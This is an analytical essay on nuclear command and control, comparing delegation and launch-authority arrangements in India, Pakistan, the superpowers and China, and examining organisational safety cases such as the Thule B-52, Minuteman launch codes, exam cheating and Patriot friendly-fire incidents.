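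| Explanation | Prediction for India | Prediction for Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure (Feaver) | Delegative | Delegative |
| Stability of civil-military relations (Feaver), judged by coups | Delegative | Assertive |
| Plans for first use | Assertive | Delegative |
| Enemy, regime and military autonomy (Arceneaux) | Assertive | Conditional |
| Observed by 2019 | Assertive | Conditional |

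Only Arceneaux's scheme gets both countries right, but it is also the only one that includes conditional control as an answer. Feaver could reply that a compromise is to be expected when time pressure favors one kind of control and distrust favors the other.

India and Pakistan also differ in too many ways for a comparison of the two to separate the possible causes. Pakistan has the weaker army, the less secure government, the more powerful generals and the plan to fire first. Arceneaux's own emphasis has changed. *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (Arceneaux 2015) found that external threats were at best a weak guide to how India and Pakistan controlled their weapons, and attributed the controls mostly to military intervention in politics. Four years later he put the conventional threat first. *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* adds Britain,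 which is a more useful comparison with India. Both have secure governments and, in his view, no conventionally superior enemy nearby, but the British armed forces have much more autonomy and the British system is delegative.

Warning time alone explains little of the contrast between India and Pakistan, because they are neighbours and a missile takes about as long to fly in either direction. Geography matters more, because the Himalayas give India a protection from invasion that Pakistan lacks on the plains around Lahore. Arceneaux's definition of a superior enemy already includes this difference, so part of his theory's success is due to geography.

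Conditional control makes an arsenal safer in peacetime but creates a danger at the start of a crisis. If India saw Pakistan moving Nasr missiles towards the front, it would have a reason to destroy them before Pakistan could fire them. Pakistani officers would know this and might feel pressure to fire first. Arceneaux (2023) adds in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that handing over launch control weakens political oversight just as each side becomes more likely to misread the other.

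### Soviet machines and American generals

Both superpowers feared decapitation and wanted to be able to retaliate without their leaders. According to Blair's *Mad Fiction* (2014), successive American presidents gave senior and middle-ranking generals and admirals conditional authority to launch, but Soviet leaders would not do this because it was "anathema in a political culture of top-down, centralized control". Instead, they dug deep command bunkers and built an apparatus that automated retaliation.

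Both states faced a very similar danger, so if time pressure alone determined their choices, both would have delegated launch authority to their officers. If only one did, something else must explain the difference, plausibly the Soviet leaders' distrust of their subordinates.

On Blair's account, American commanders kept their delegated launch authority partly because President Kennedy was reluctant to confront the military. Kennedy's advisers recommended ending the authority, which Eisenhower had granted, but Blair writes that Kennedy worried about his standing with the Pentagon if he overruled a revered general like Eisenhower. He neither renewed the authority nor withdrew it. Thomas Power, who commanded the strategic bombers and missiles during the Cuban missile crisis, had no doubt that he could order an attack if he lost contact with the president. This account fits Arceneaux's point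 about military autonomy better than it fits the idea of a national habit of trusting subordinates.

Both the Soviet Union and the United States combined human decisions with automatic steps. If Podvig is right that an officer had to send Perimeter's launch order, the system was a narrow form of predelegation, which Blair thought Soviet leaders could not accept. The United States built an automatic step into its Minuteman missiles. Blair confirms that a lone crew's vote takes effect when the one-vote timer runs out, unless another crew vetoes it.

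Despite their different political cultures, both superpowers also prepared to launch on warning. Blair thought that both came to prefer striking first because neither was sure it could retaliate after a decapitating attack.

### Why distrust can lead to a machine

A leader who insists that nothing happen without his order might still want a system that could launch after his death, if he distrusts his officers more than he distrusts equipment. If he fears a decapitation strike, he can give commanders the authority to retaliate, have a machine do it, or accept that there may be no retaliation. Distrust of his officers rules out the first option, and if he also rejects the third, only the machine is left.

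The machine also lets a leader keep control for longer. He can leave it switched off until a crisis and keep the switch himself, whereas an officer who has the codes in peacetime could misuse them at any time. The leader can therefore insist on strict positive control in peacetime and still change to negative control when he expects an attack. Pakistan's arrangements change at a similar point, but the ability to launch passes to officers.

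India shows that distrust of the military does not by itself lead a state to automate launch decisions. Its politicians worked hard to keep nuclear weapons away from soldiers, but there is no sign that they wanted a machine to retaliate for them. They planned to absorb the first strike, named successors to the prime minister and accepted a slow response. Because they were willing to wait, they did not have to choose whether to trust a general or a sensor with the decision to launch. A leader is more likely to want automated retaliation if he distrusts his officers, fears decapitation and thinks that retaliation must be certain or quick.

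North Korea appears to meet all of these conditions, and its 2022 law provides for an automatic strike. Yet there is no sign of a machine to carry out such a strike, and Arceneaux classes the country's system as conditional, with officers launching the weapons. The conditions may make a state want automation without giving it the sensors, communication links or confidence to build an automated system.

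A leader who relies on a machine still has to trust the engineers who designed it, the crews who maintain it and whoever is supposed to turn it off. He also loses the possibility that an officer might refuse to carry out a mistaken launch. Two of the Soviet insiders quoted earlier said that the General Staff or its chief had rejected fully automatic retaliation. If they were right, the officers whom the leadership supposedly distrusted kept a person in the system.

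### Is culture an explanation?

Blair makes the claim about Soviet culture in a single sentence and offers no separate evidence for it. If the only evidence that Soviet culture was centralised is that Soviet leaders refused to delegate, then citing culture only restates the refusal. The claim would explain the refusal only if the same attitude showed up outside nuclear policy, preferably before the nuclear decision.

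The Indian case provides such evidence. Nehru's government abolished the post of commander-in-chief decades before India had a usable bomb, and later governments were still resisting a unified command long afterwards. An observer who knew nothing about the warheads could have concluded that Indian politicians did not want powerful generals. To be equally strong, the Soviet argument would need evidence that party leaders restricted their commanders in similar ways in conventional war. A record of party leaders considering predelegation and rejecting it because they did not want powerful commanders would be better still.

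Material differences might also explain much of what Blair attributes to culture. The United States had forces stationed around the world, and a commander in the Pacific who might lose contact with Washington needed authority of his own. The Soviet Union kept more of its forces close to home, where a few central command posts could reach them.

The contrast may also be partly due to timing, since the two states made their choices almost thirty years apart. When Eisenhower signed his broad authorisation in 1957, no rocket could have broadcast a launch order across the country, so he could prepare for the loss of Washington only by relying on people. By the time Perimeter entered service in 1985, Soviet engineers could build such a rocket.

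Arsenal size explains less of the difference. A large arsenal should make a state more patient, since enough weapons would survive to retaliate. Yet both superpowers had enormous arsenals and still feared decapitation, and short warning times increased that fear. These pressures explain why each state wanted an arrangement that would still work if its leaders were killed, but not why one relied on generals and the other on equipment in a bunker.

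Present-day Russia could in principle be used to test the cultural argument, since a lasting habit of central control should still be visible there. Arceneaux reports that a Russian launch requires the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to act together, which looks like strong central control. But he also classes the system as conditional and expects Russia to remove its locks early in a crisis, which suggests weaker central control. His description of the peacetime arsenal is also doubtful. He writes that Russia keeps warheads separate from its ballistic missiles, whereas Blair described both countries' strategic missiles as armed and ready to fire. Arceneaux's account may fit the shorter-range weapons in Russia's central stores, but it is a poor basis for conclusions about the long-range missiles that Perimeter would launch.

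"Distrust of officers" is a better name than "culture" for what Blair probably had in mind. It is narrower, it can change with the government, and researchers can look for evidence of it in promotions, coup fears and the rules for conventional forces. It also links his argument to Feaver's, since both expect leaders to keep weapons from officers they do not trust. Blair adds that leaders who also fear decapitation may look for a substitute for those officers. The Soviet Union is the only state known to have gone far toward creating one.

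## China's shift from stored warheads to launch on warning

In 2019 China had about 290 nuclear warheads and normally kept them apart from its missiles, so it could not have launched within the half hour that an American land-based missile takes to arrive. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, puts the arsenal at about 620 warheads today and counts some 320 new missile silos. The US Defense Department believes that China wants to be able to fire from those silos before an incoming attack lands, which would be a shift from its earlier reliance on retaliating afterwards.

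### Stored warheads and a central order

Mao Zedong and Zhou Enlai wanted a small force that could destroy a few cities in response to a nuclear attack, and since 1964 China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. A force with that purpose can respond slowly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes it as on low alert, with warheads and missiles stored separately. India long had a similar arrangement. Separate storage physically enforces positive control, because crews that lost contact with Beijing would have no armed missiles to fire.

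Under this arrangement, an enemy might destroy the force before anyone could assemble it. According to Zhang, Chinese leaders thought their arsenal was sufficient in the 1980s because it could strike back at Soviet cities. After 2011 they came to see the United States as the main adversary. They feared that American weapons could destroy much of the force on the ground and that missile defences could stop some of what was left.

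The Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, holds authority over nuclear weapons. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites a 2024 American study which concludes that a launch order would most likely go straight from the commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns. This would save time and keep regional commanders out of the decision.

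Accounts differ on who within the leadership can give the order. According to *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an opinion piece in AI Frontiers, the commission's chairman, Xi Jinping, holds sole authority under a "Chairman Responsibility System". *Nuclear weapons of China*, an online encyclopedia article, says that the Politburo and the commission must jointly authorise both an alert and any use. Both sources are weak evidence. Both could be right if one describes the formal procedure and the other describes who would decide in practice. A committee could meet while soldiers fetched warheads from storage, but it would struggle to meet during a missile's flight. A faster posture would therefore tend to leave the decision to Xi, whatever the formal rule.

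### Early warning counterstrike

The Pentagon calls China's launch on warning "early warning counterstrike." It is still positive control, but it removes the delay once caused by keeping warheads in storage.

Chinese publications suggested a move toward launch on warning before the new silos became public. The government's 2015 paper on military strategy prioritized early warning and rapid response. In 2020 a textbook from China's National Defense University, *The Science of Military Strategy*, called for keeping land-based missiles on high alert. In 2021 several private groups, including the Federation of American Scientists, revealed three silo fields with room for up to 320 launchers. The Pentagon judged in its 2024 report on China's military that at least some of the silos held missiles, and in its 2025 report that more than 100 did.

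China has also tested launching several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, in December 2024, after a similar test in September 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. The Heritage Foundation quotes the Pentagon's assessment that China probably added two early-warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. Erickson (2025), summarising the same Pentagon report, writes that these satellites can reportedly detect a missile within about 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three or four minutes. Large ground radars can then probably track the warheads from thousands of kilometres away.

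As in Blair's American timetable, that would leave about 26 minutes of a 30-minute flight. Nobody outside the Chinese system knows how many of those minutes it would take to reach Xi, brief him and send an order to the silos.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anyone with satellite images can count silos, but the claims about loaded missiles, rapid launches and satellite performance come from the Pentagon, which does not publish its sources. China's arms control paper of November 2025 mentions improvements in early warning and rapid response but does not confirm that China plans to launch before a detonation. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes only an "increasing interest" in such a posture.

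A missile in a silo may also have no warhead. Kristensen (2026) thinks that most Chinese warheads are normally still in storage, and that about 34 might have been on missiles in January 2026. He calls the estimate very uncertain. It rests partly on American reports that some land-based missiles go to higher readiness during exercises, and on private hints from officials that submarines on patrol may carry armed missiles. Even if all 34 warheads were in the new silos, roughly two-thirds of the loaded silos would hold missiles without warheads, which could not be used in a nuclear counterstrike. On these figures, China has built much of the equipment for launch on warning but does not keep most of its force ready for it day to day. It could mount more warheads in a crisis, as Pakistan plans to do.

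The silos could either reduce or increase the pressure to launch on warning. An attacker would have to use at least one warhead on each of about 320 silos, so more of the force might survive and China could more safely wait. But silos cannot move, and their positions are public. A leader who thought an attack was large enough to destroy them all would have a reason to launch before confirming it was real, which he would not have with missiles hidden in submarines or on trucks.

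Launch on warning also strains China's promise of no first use. China can argue that it has kept its word if the warning is correct, since the enemy has already fired, but launching on a false warning would mean starting a nuclear war while believing that it was retaliating. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (2026) treats abandonment of the promise as a possible interpretation, but not necessarily the most likely one.

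### The review of 904 Chinese writings

The best-known evidence on which error Chinese specialists fear more comes from Saalman's *Fear of False Negatives* (2018). She reviewed 904 Chinese-language writings on AI and autonomy in military systems, and called the review preliminary. The writings included technical and strategic articles, papers and books from universities, military academies and defence companies. The institutions included a school for armoured forces, a naval aviation institute, a missile design academy and a fibre optics laboratory.

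Most of the writings dealt with modest improvements to existing equipment: detecting faults, training crews, running simulations and processing data from remote sensors. Saalman also found that American analysts tended to worry that a warning system would raise a false alarm, while Chinese analysts worried much more that their sensors would miss an attack, especially a fast and stealthy precision strike.

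Saalman (2019) returned to the subject in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, drawing on research into 400 newer technical writings. She found that they still emphasized unmanned aircraft and submarines and faster, more accurate responses. China's 2019 defence paper had dropped the phrase "rapid response", but she thought the idea still guided the technical work. The phrase is back in the 2025 arms control paper. She found little or no discussion of keeping a human in the loop, and warned that fear of missing an attack could lead China to automate more of its command system and so produce a false alarm.

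The review is good evidence of what engineers were working on but weaker evidence of how China would launch a missile. Few of the institutions she names have an obvious role in nuclear command. In her 2019 chapter, she does not report how many of the 904 works discussed either kind of error, so the contrast with American analysts is based on her reading of the literature, not a count. The one paper she cites on the absence of humans is about data links for drones, and their designers may have had no reason to discuss who decides to launch nuclear weapons.

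### Why fear of a missed attack favours speed

The priority changes how much evidence an alarm needs. Let p be the chance that an attack is real, M the harm from missing a real attack and F the harm from a false alarm. Raising the alarm is worthwhile if pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently if p exceeds F/(F + M). If both errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a missed attack is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10%, and an alarm that only just passes it will be false about nine times out of ten.

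As RAND argued for American bombers, a low threshold is reasonable for reversible steps, such as sending mobile missiles out of their garrisons, but it becomes dangerous when the next step is a launch.

Fear of missing an attack also makes human deliberation look like a defect. A person who doubts a correct warning, or takes too long to believe it, causes the same failure as a sensor that misses the attack. In Saalman's 2019 volume, East Asian experts saw an advantage in machines that decide by objective criteria, because such machines would avoid human error and respond faster. A planner who shares that view will want to remove pauses from the command system, even though many of them exist to give people time to notice a mistake.

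But a faster launch only partly addresses the fear that Saalman describes. If the sensors miss a stealthy attack, there is no warning to launch on. Surviving that kind of attack requires weapons the enemy cannot find, or a means of ordering retaliation after the damage is done, which Perimeter was meant to provide. Saalman also thought that China might feel less insecure about a surprise attack if it had better sensors and was sure it could retaliate.

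### False alarms and fused sensors

Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, cite several Chinese studies of false alarms, some by researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy. One from 2019 examined sources of radiation in space that can trigger false alarms in infrared satellites, and another from 2020 reviewed ways to suppress those alarms. A 2021 paper proposed combining several scans before reporting a target.

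In 2021 an expert writing in the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Richter and Tom read his warning as an indirect criticism of China's posture.

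They nevertheless doubt that China follows the American practice of waiting for two physically different kinds of sensor to report an attack. China has both infrared satellites and large radars, so it could adopt this practice. But Chinese researchers have put more effort into data fusion, in which software combines the readings of many sensors into one assessment. Fusion reduces noise, works faster and is more reliable if one sensor fails, but it can also hide a disagreement between sensors that a person ought to know about.

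Combining sensor data into a single probability can produce a high estimate of attack even when one type of sensor detects almost nothing. Suppose the odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000 before any signal arrives. A satellite then reports something 100,000 times more likely to appear in an attack than in a false alarm, which raises the odds to 100 to 1. The radars detect almost nothing, a result ten times more likely in a false alarm, so the odds fall to 10 to 1. The combined estimate is therefore a 91% chance of attack. A rule requiring both sensors to confirm an attack would prevent a launch, because the radars have not confirmed anything. If the satellite has a fault that its designers did not foresee, the figure of 100,000 is wrong, which makes the 91% wrong too.

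Richter and Tom say they would change their minds if they saw evidence that fused results only advise the operators, separate assessments for each type of sensor, or more discussion of false alarms by political leaders. They find few of these signs in Chinese journals. That is concerning but not strong evidence that the safeguard is missing, because a government would probably keep such a rule secret. More worryingly, they mention that a research director in the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

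Chinese military writers also want to detect cruise missiles and stealth bombers, but Richter and Tom conclude that this is mainly for air and missile defence rather than for launching nuclear weapons quickly. Cruise missiles give off little heat, follow no predictable arc and may carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so detecting them would be a poor trigger for a nuclear counterstrike.

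### AI in nuclear-related systems

In open sources, AI appears mostly in sensors, guidance and planning. Saalman's 2026 survey lists systems that use AI or probably could, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. The table lists the examples most closely related to warning and nuclear strike.

| System | Use of AI | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jilin-1 observation satellite | Identifies small objects, with a reported precision of 95% | In use since April 2022 |
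| Taijing-4 03 radar satellite | Identifies targets quickly | Probable; details emerged in May 2024 |
| Multi-radar target recognition | Combines data from several radars by deep learning | A state missile company began work by 2015 |
| Hypersonic missile tracking | Predicts the path of a manoeuvring weapon | Reported research at the Air Force Early Warning Academy |
| Cyber early-warning platform | Senses threats to networks | Reported military contract, November 2020 |
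| H-6N and H-20 bombers | Combines sensor data and helps crews decide | Possible |
| DF-26 missile | Recognises moving ships | Possible |

Saalman's 2019 volume also discusses using neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, to steer hypersonic gliders. Most of the Chinese papers on these gliders that she surveyed were about getting them past missile defences, and only one focused on intercepting them. China has left open whether the gliders will carry nuclear warheads.

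None of these uses lets a machine decide whether to launch, though a system that identifies targets or combines radar data could still influence the decision.

Chinese experts disagree about whether this would help. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when rival states do not trust each other. It also warned that AI could cause trouble just by weakening a country's confidence in its ability to retaliate, for instance if American systems became able to track mobile missile launchers. The resulting arms race could push states into deploying unsafe AI. Lu Chuanying, a specialist in internet governance, wrote in 2025 that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would leave leaders doubting its decisions in an emergency.

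China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* reports similar disagreements about early warning. Supporters hope AI will sort data faster than staff can, separate real warnings from false ones and give commanders more time. It might also suggest responses. Critics point out that a model would have very little real data on nuclear attacks to learn from. An enemy could deceive it by hiding or displaying the signs it weighs most heavily, or could plant faked recordings of leaders for intelligence analysts to find. Analysts at the National University of Defense Technology worry that a cyberattack could disable nuclear systems before anyone could identify the attacker. This would add to the pressure to fire, particularly in a state that launches on warning.

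These writers are academics and military researchers, and outsiders cannot tell how much they influence the people who design launch procedures. Xi did agree with President Biden in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, still says the extent of AI in nuclear command systems is increasingly uncertain.

### If no order came from Beijing

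Public evidence is weakest on what Chinese forces would do if an attack killed Xi before he gave an order. Official papers set out principles but almost no procedures, so outsiders do not know who would inherit his authority over the weapons, whether any commander has been given that authority in advance, or what a missile crew is supposed to do after losing contact.

When most warheads were in storage, who could order a launch made little difference in the first hour, since no crew could have fired. It matters more as more silos hold armed missiles. If only Xi can order a launch, China has the same reason to fear decapitation that led the superpowers to adopt predelegation and Perimeter.

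The little available evidence suggests that China relies on the survival of its leadership's command network rather than on an automated system for retaliation. The 2024 study that Saalman cites describes command posts in hardened bunkers, on trucks and in aircraft. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to maintain automated retaliation alongside early warning counterstrike, largely because of the expert warnings and Xi's statement with Biden. Neither piece of evidence is decisive, since the Soviet Union also had command bunkers and still built Perimeter in secret.

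## How military organisations treat safeguards and automatic modes

A government can adopt positive control, pay for coded locks and write strict launch rules, but crews, commanders and inspectors determine how those safeguards work in practice. Two services of the same state can apply the same rule differently. The American political scientist Scott Sagan asked whether any organisation could keep a large arsenal safe for long. In *The Limits of Safety* (Sagan, 1993), he tested two theories about dangerous technology against the record of the American nuclear forces.

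### Two theories of accidents

High reliability theory came from researchers who studied organisations that could easily have had disasters but had not. *Organizing for Reliability* describes how they began with a workshop aboard the aircraft carrier USS Carl Vinson and came to think that backup equipment and strict procedures work only alongside a certain mindset and culture. The theory's premise is that a well-designed organisation can make up for the mistakes of its members, who need not be perfectly rational. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features the theory's supporters look for, including leaders who put safety first, independent backup channels, constant training, and authority for the people closest to a danger to act on it.

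The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, developed normal accident theory. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in any system with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, so a fault can spread before anyone understands it. In his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Sagan and Waltz, 2003), Sagan argues that large arsenals have both properties, since they must be complex and their designers want them to retaliate promptly. He adds that people in the organisations that run these arsenals also care about budgets, careers and their unit's independence, which can conflict with safety.

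The two theories make opposite predictions about the usual remedies.

| Remedy | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Backup devices | One works when another fails | They make the system harder to understand, and one fault may disable several |
| Learning from mistakes | Near misses lead to corrections | Leaders blame operators, so operators hide near misses |
| Discipline and loyalty | People follow safe procedures under pressure | People protect the organisation's reputation and dismiss critics |

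Sagan thought the United States was a hard test for the pessimistic theory, because its military was highly professional and under firm civilian control. If safety problems persisted there, he expected them to be worse elsewhere.

### The bomber over Thule

One of Sagan's cases concerns the radar at Thule in Greenland, which watched for Soviet missiles. SAC planned to launch its bombers on warning, so if the link to the radar went dead, its officers needed to know whether the cause was a broken cable or a Soviet bomb. NORAD installed sensors at the base that would report a nuclear explosion by radio. SAC wanted confirmation from a source it controlled, so it also kept a B-52 circling overhead to check whether the base had been destroyed.

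The B-52 belonged to the airborne alert force and carried thermonuclear bombs. According to Sagan, nobody at the Pentagon or SAC headquarters imagined that it might crash and that one of its bombs might explode. An explosion near the base could have cut the radar link, set off the sensors and ended radio contact with the aircraft, and officers would have taken all of this as evidence of a Soviet attack. If each of these three channels had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false indication on a particular day, and the channels were independent, the chance of all three doing so that day would be one in a billion. But a single crash could affect all three, so the chance of a false confirmation was at least the chance of a crash that set off a bomb.

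The B-52 that crashed in Greenland in January 1968 was on this mission. It hit the sea ice a few miles from the base, and the conventional explosives in its bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion.

This case supports normal accident theory on redundancy, since the third channel created a new way for all three to fail. A high reliability theorist could reply that the bombs' own safety features worked. The evidence on learning is less favourable to high reliability theory, because SAC went on planning to fly armed B-52s over Thule in future crises even after civilians cancelled the airborne alert in response to the crashes. Wiese quotes an assurance that today's Minuteman system has no single points of failure, but someone could have said the same about the three channels at Thule.

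A near miss rarely settles the argument between normal accident theorists and high reliability theorists, because the first group can point to what went wrong and the second to the safeguard that held. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) criticises both theories for using ambiguous concepts and for confusing reliability with safety. A nuclear crew that carries out every authenticated order on time is highly reliable, but it would carry out a mistaken order just as reliably. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan writes that American nuclear forces had been less successful than people knew but more successful than anyone should have expected.

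### Strategic Air Command's culture

SAC had many of the features that high reliability theorists recommend. *The SAC Mentality* (Deaile 2007) traces SAC's habits to Curtis LeMay, who took over in 1948 and told his crews to behave as if they were already at war. He standardised their procedures and constantly tested the crews. SAC began its ground alert in October 1957 with 11% of its force and reached its target of one third in 1960. The Kennedy administration raised the share to half in 1961.

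When the alarm sounded, crews ran to their aircraft without knowing whether it was an exercise. They found out by decoding a message or contacting the command centre. In one type of exercise they reported ready to start their engines, in another they started them, and in a third they taxied to the runway, applied full power and stopped at 50 knots. Crews therefore practised the reversible steps until they were routine. An attack still required a separate codeword, and three crew members had to take part in opening a safe and checking the codeword.

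SAC punished mistakes severely. Wing commanders had to explain flying accidents to SAC's commander in person. Under LeMay they usually left with a recommendation, but General Horace Wade recalled that under Thomas Power, who succeeded LeMay in 1957, nine out of ten lost their jobs. Edward Jedrziewski, a B-47 crew member whose published recollections Deaile cites, wrote that the reward for handling an alert correctly was to escape punishment.

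This approach seems to have produced careful flying, since SAC had the lowest accident rate in the Air Force. But fear also gives people a reason to hide mistakes, and hidden mistakes don't appear in an accident rate. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana seriously breached the safety rules by rigging their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them independently. Sagan reports that during an investigation after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out.

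The officers at Malmstrom broke the rules to be ready sooner, so fear of punishment cannot fully explain what happened there. SAC valued readiness as highly as correct procedure, and sometimes more. Power put the first Atlas missiles on alert in 1959, when the technology barely worked. A year later he rated the missile programme's reliability at zero, after only three of sixteen test launches had reached their targets.

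SAC's pilots distrusted missiles, and one planner remarked that "there is no way to build guts into a computer". They favoured the bomber partly because a commander could recall it. This was a good safety argument, but it also suited men whose status depended on flying. In 1956 LeMay ranked the intercontinental missile sixth among the Air Force's weapons, behind four new aircraft and a cruise missile. SAC's preference for a weapon with a pilot happened to favour the one that could turn back, and SAC might not have objected to an automatic system that left pilots in charge.

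### The Minuteman codes

Locks caused conflict because they help prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons but can hinder authorized use. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied troops had access to some of them. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, also wanted locks on the Minuteman missiles in the United States.

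In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) describes asking McNamara about those locks. McNamara was confident that they had been in use, but Blair told him that SAC had set the codes to eight zeros, which every crew knew. Blair thought SAC worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock delaying a real one.

The claim attracted attention again in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

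Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's manuals. The 1973 edition states that the code switches on the launch panel are normally set to 00000000. In its launch checklist, a crew member turns an adjacent switch to "enable", but there is no step for entering a code received from outside. The March 1978 checklist adds a step in which the crew inserts an unlock code.

According to SAC's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, SAC wanted to let one member of each two-person crew sleep on duty so that fewer crews could cover the same shifts. It first had to eliminate the launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code. From then on, the code would arrive with the launch order.

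Blair's account is more convincing than the Air Force's. SAC's history confirms the important point, that crews had previously held everything they needed to launch. Blair could not have seen the panels of the 1960s himself, since he served in the Air Force only from 1972 to 1974, according to the National Park Service. The Air Force's statement might be defensible if the Air Force regarded the zeros as a blank setting and not a code. Either way, the lock did not stop a crew from launching without an order, though other safeguards applied, including the two-person rule and the need for a second launch vote.

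SAC accepted a real code in place of the zeros when doing so solved a staffing problem. Blair writes that crews had been sleeping on duty all along and that the Air Force had ignored it. If so, the two-person rule had been weaker in practice than on paper, and the new code made up for a habit that orders had not changed.

### The Royal Navy's trusted officers

Britain's Royal Navy openly rejected such locks. In the 1960s Solly Zuckerman, the defence ministry's chief scientific adviser, proposed fitting them to British weapons. The Navy replied, in documents the BBC reported in 2007, that it would be "invidious" to suggest that senior officers might defy clear orders. Its missile submarines still carry no lock that needs a code from London. Royal Air Force crews armed their nuclear bombs with a key similar to one for a bicycle lock until the force withdrew its last ones in 1998.

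Besides trust, the Navy's decision reflected the difficulty of getting a code to a submarine. A submarine on patrol avoids transmitting and may receive messages only intermittently, and a code held in London would be lost if London were destroyed. A lock would therefore be more likely to prevent an ordered launch from a submarine than from a silo with several buried cables. The Navy relies instead on requiring several people to cooperate to fire a missile, which makes a lone rogue officer an unlikely danger but offers less protection if the captain persuades the others.

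The same difference existed within the United States. Silo crews have needed an outside code to launch since 1977, but American missile submarines had no comparable lock until the 1990s, when the Navy began keeping a key needed for firing in a safe whose combination arrives with the launch order. Both services followed positive control throughout, but for about twenty years the Navy relied on submarine crews to obey it without a lock to enforce it.

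### Inspection and cheating after the Cold War

After the Air Force disbanded SAC in 1992, some of the command's discipline lapsed. On 31 August 2007 a B-52 flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that nobody knew were aboard. It then sat unguarded for nine hours before anyone noticed the missiles.

The crew that loaded the missiles had not checked whether they were armed with nuclear warheads. Spencer, Ludin and Nelson (2012), in *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons*, found that the loading checklist no longer required this check, so a crew could follow it exactly without discovering the warheads. Someone had removed the step during the previous ten years. Strategic Air Command had kept its procedures uniform, but after it was disbanded, units changed them locally and seldom asked headquarters for approval.

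The Air Force responded with more inspections. Seven years later, an independent review for the Department of Defense (2014) found that the inspections had themselves become a problem. The reviewers visited six Navy and seven Air Force nuclear sites and wrote that leaders demanded "micro-perfection", meaning no mistakes in any task, however minor, largely to avoid outside criticism. One person's error, combined with one inspector's judgement, could cause a whole submarine or missile wing to fail its inspection.

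The department had dropped many of the record-keeping requirements in its programme for checking that nuclear personnel were fit for duty. But the reviewers found no commander who had stopped the extra work, because most saw it as a defence against inspectors. The reviewers concluded that elaborate measures against small errors could increase the overall risk to the mission.

Testing had similar effects. In 2014 investigators found that missile officers at Malmstrom had been cheating on their monthly exams. NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes* gives an initial count of 34 officers, and the Air Force eventually decertified 92. Sailors at a Navy reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina, had also cheated. According to the Department of Defense review, the exams at both places had become career-defining. When too many people did well, examiners in parts of both services made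 the tests harder by asking obscure questions or requiring people to memorise procedures that they should never perform from memory.

Because of the cheating, high test scores were no longer good evidence of competence, and a headquarters that relied on them to estimate how well crews would perform would have been too confident. The cheating does not show that these officers would have mishandled a launch order, and the reviewers praised the crews' dedication.

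The Air Force's investigation at Malmstrom examined leadership and culture, whereas the Navy's in Charleston concentrated on the people accused, although the head of the Navy's reactor programme was looking at the wider causes. Bomber pilots wanted to fly because promotion depended on it, while missile officers wanted to become instructors, which cut their underground shifts from eight a month to two. Despite these differences, the reviewers found surprisingly similar attitudes across the submarine, bomber and missile forces.

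### Patriot and Aegis

No state has used an automatic nuclear launch system in war, so the closest working comparison is air defence. The US Army's Patriot batteries and the Navy's Aegis ships can detect a target, classify it and fire with little or no human action. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. Patriot's computer classified it as a missile aimed at the battery's radar, and the aircraft did not respond to the signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. A British board of inquiry found that the US Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States,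 so the crew knew less about the air traffic overhead. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

The second was an American F/A-18, which a Patriot battery destroyed on 2 April after its computer falsely reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes what happened in *Army of None* (2018). The launchers were on standby as a precaution after the first accident. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to ready. She intended only to prepare, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

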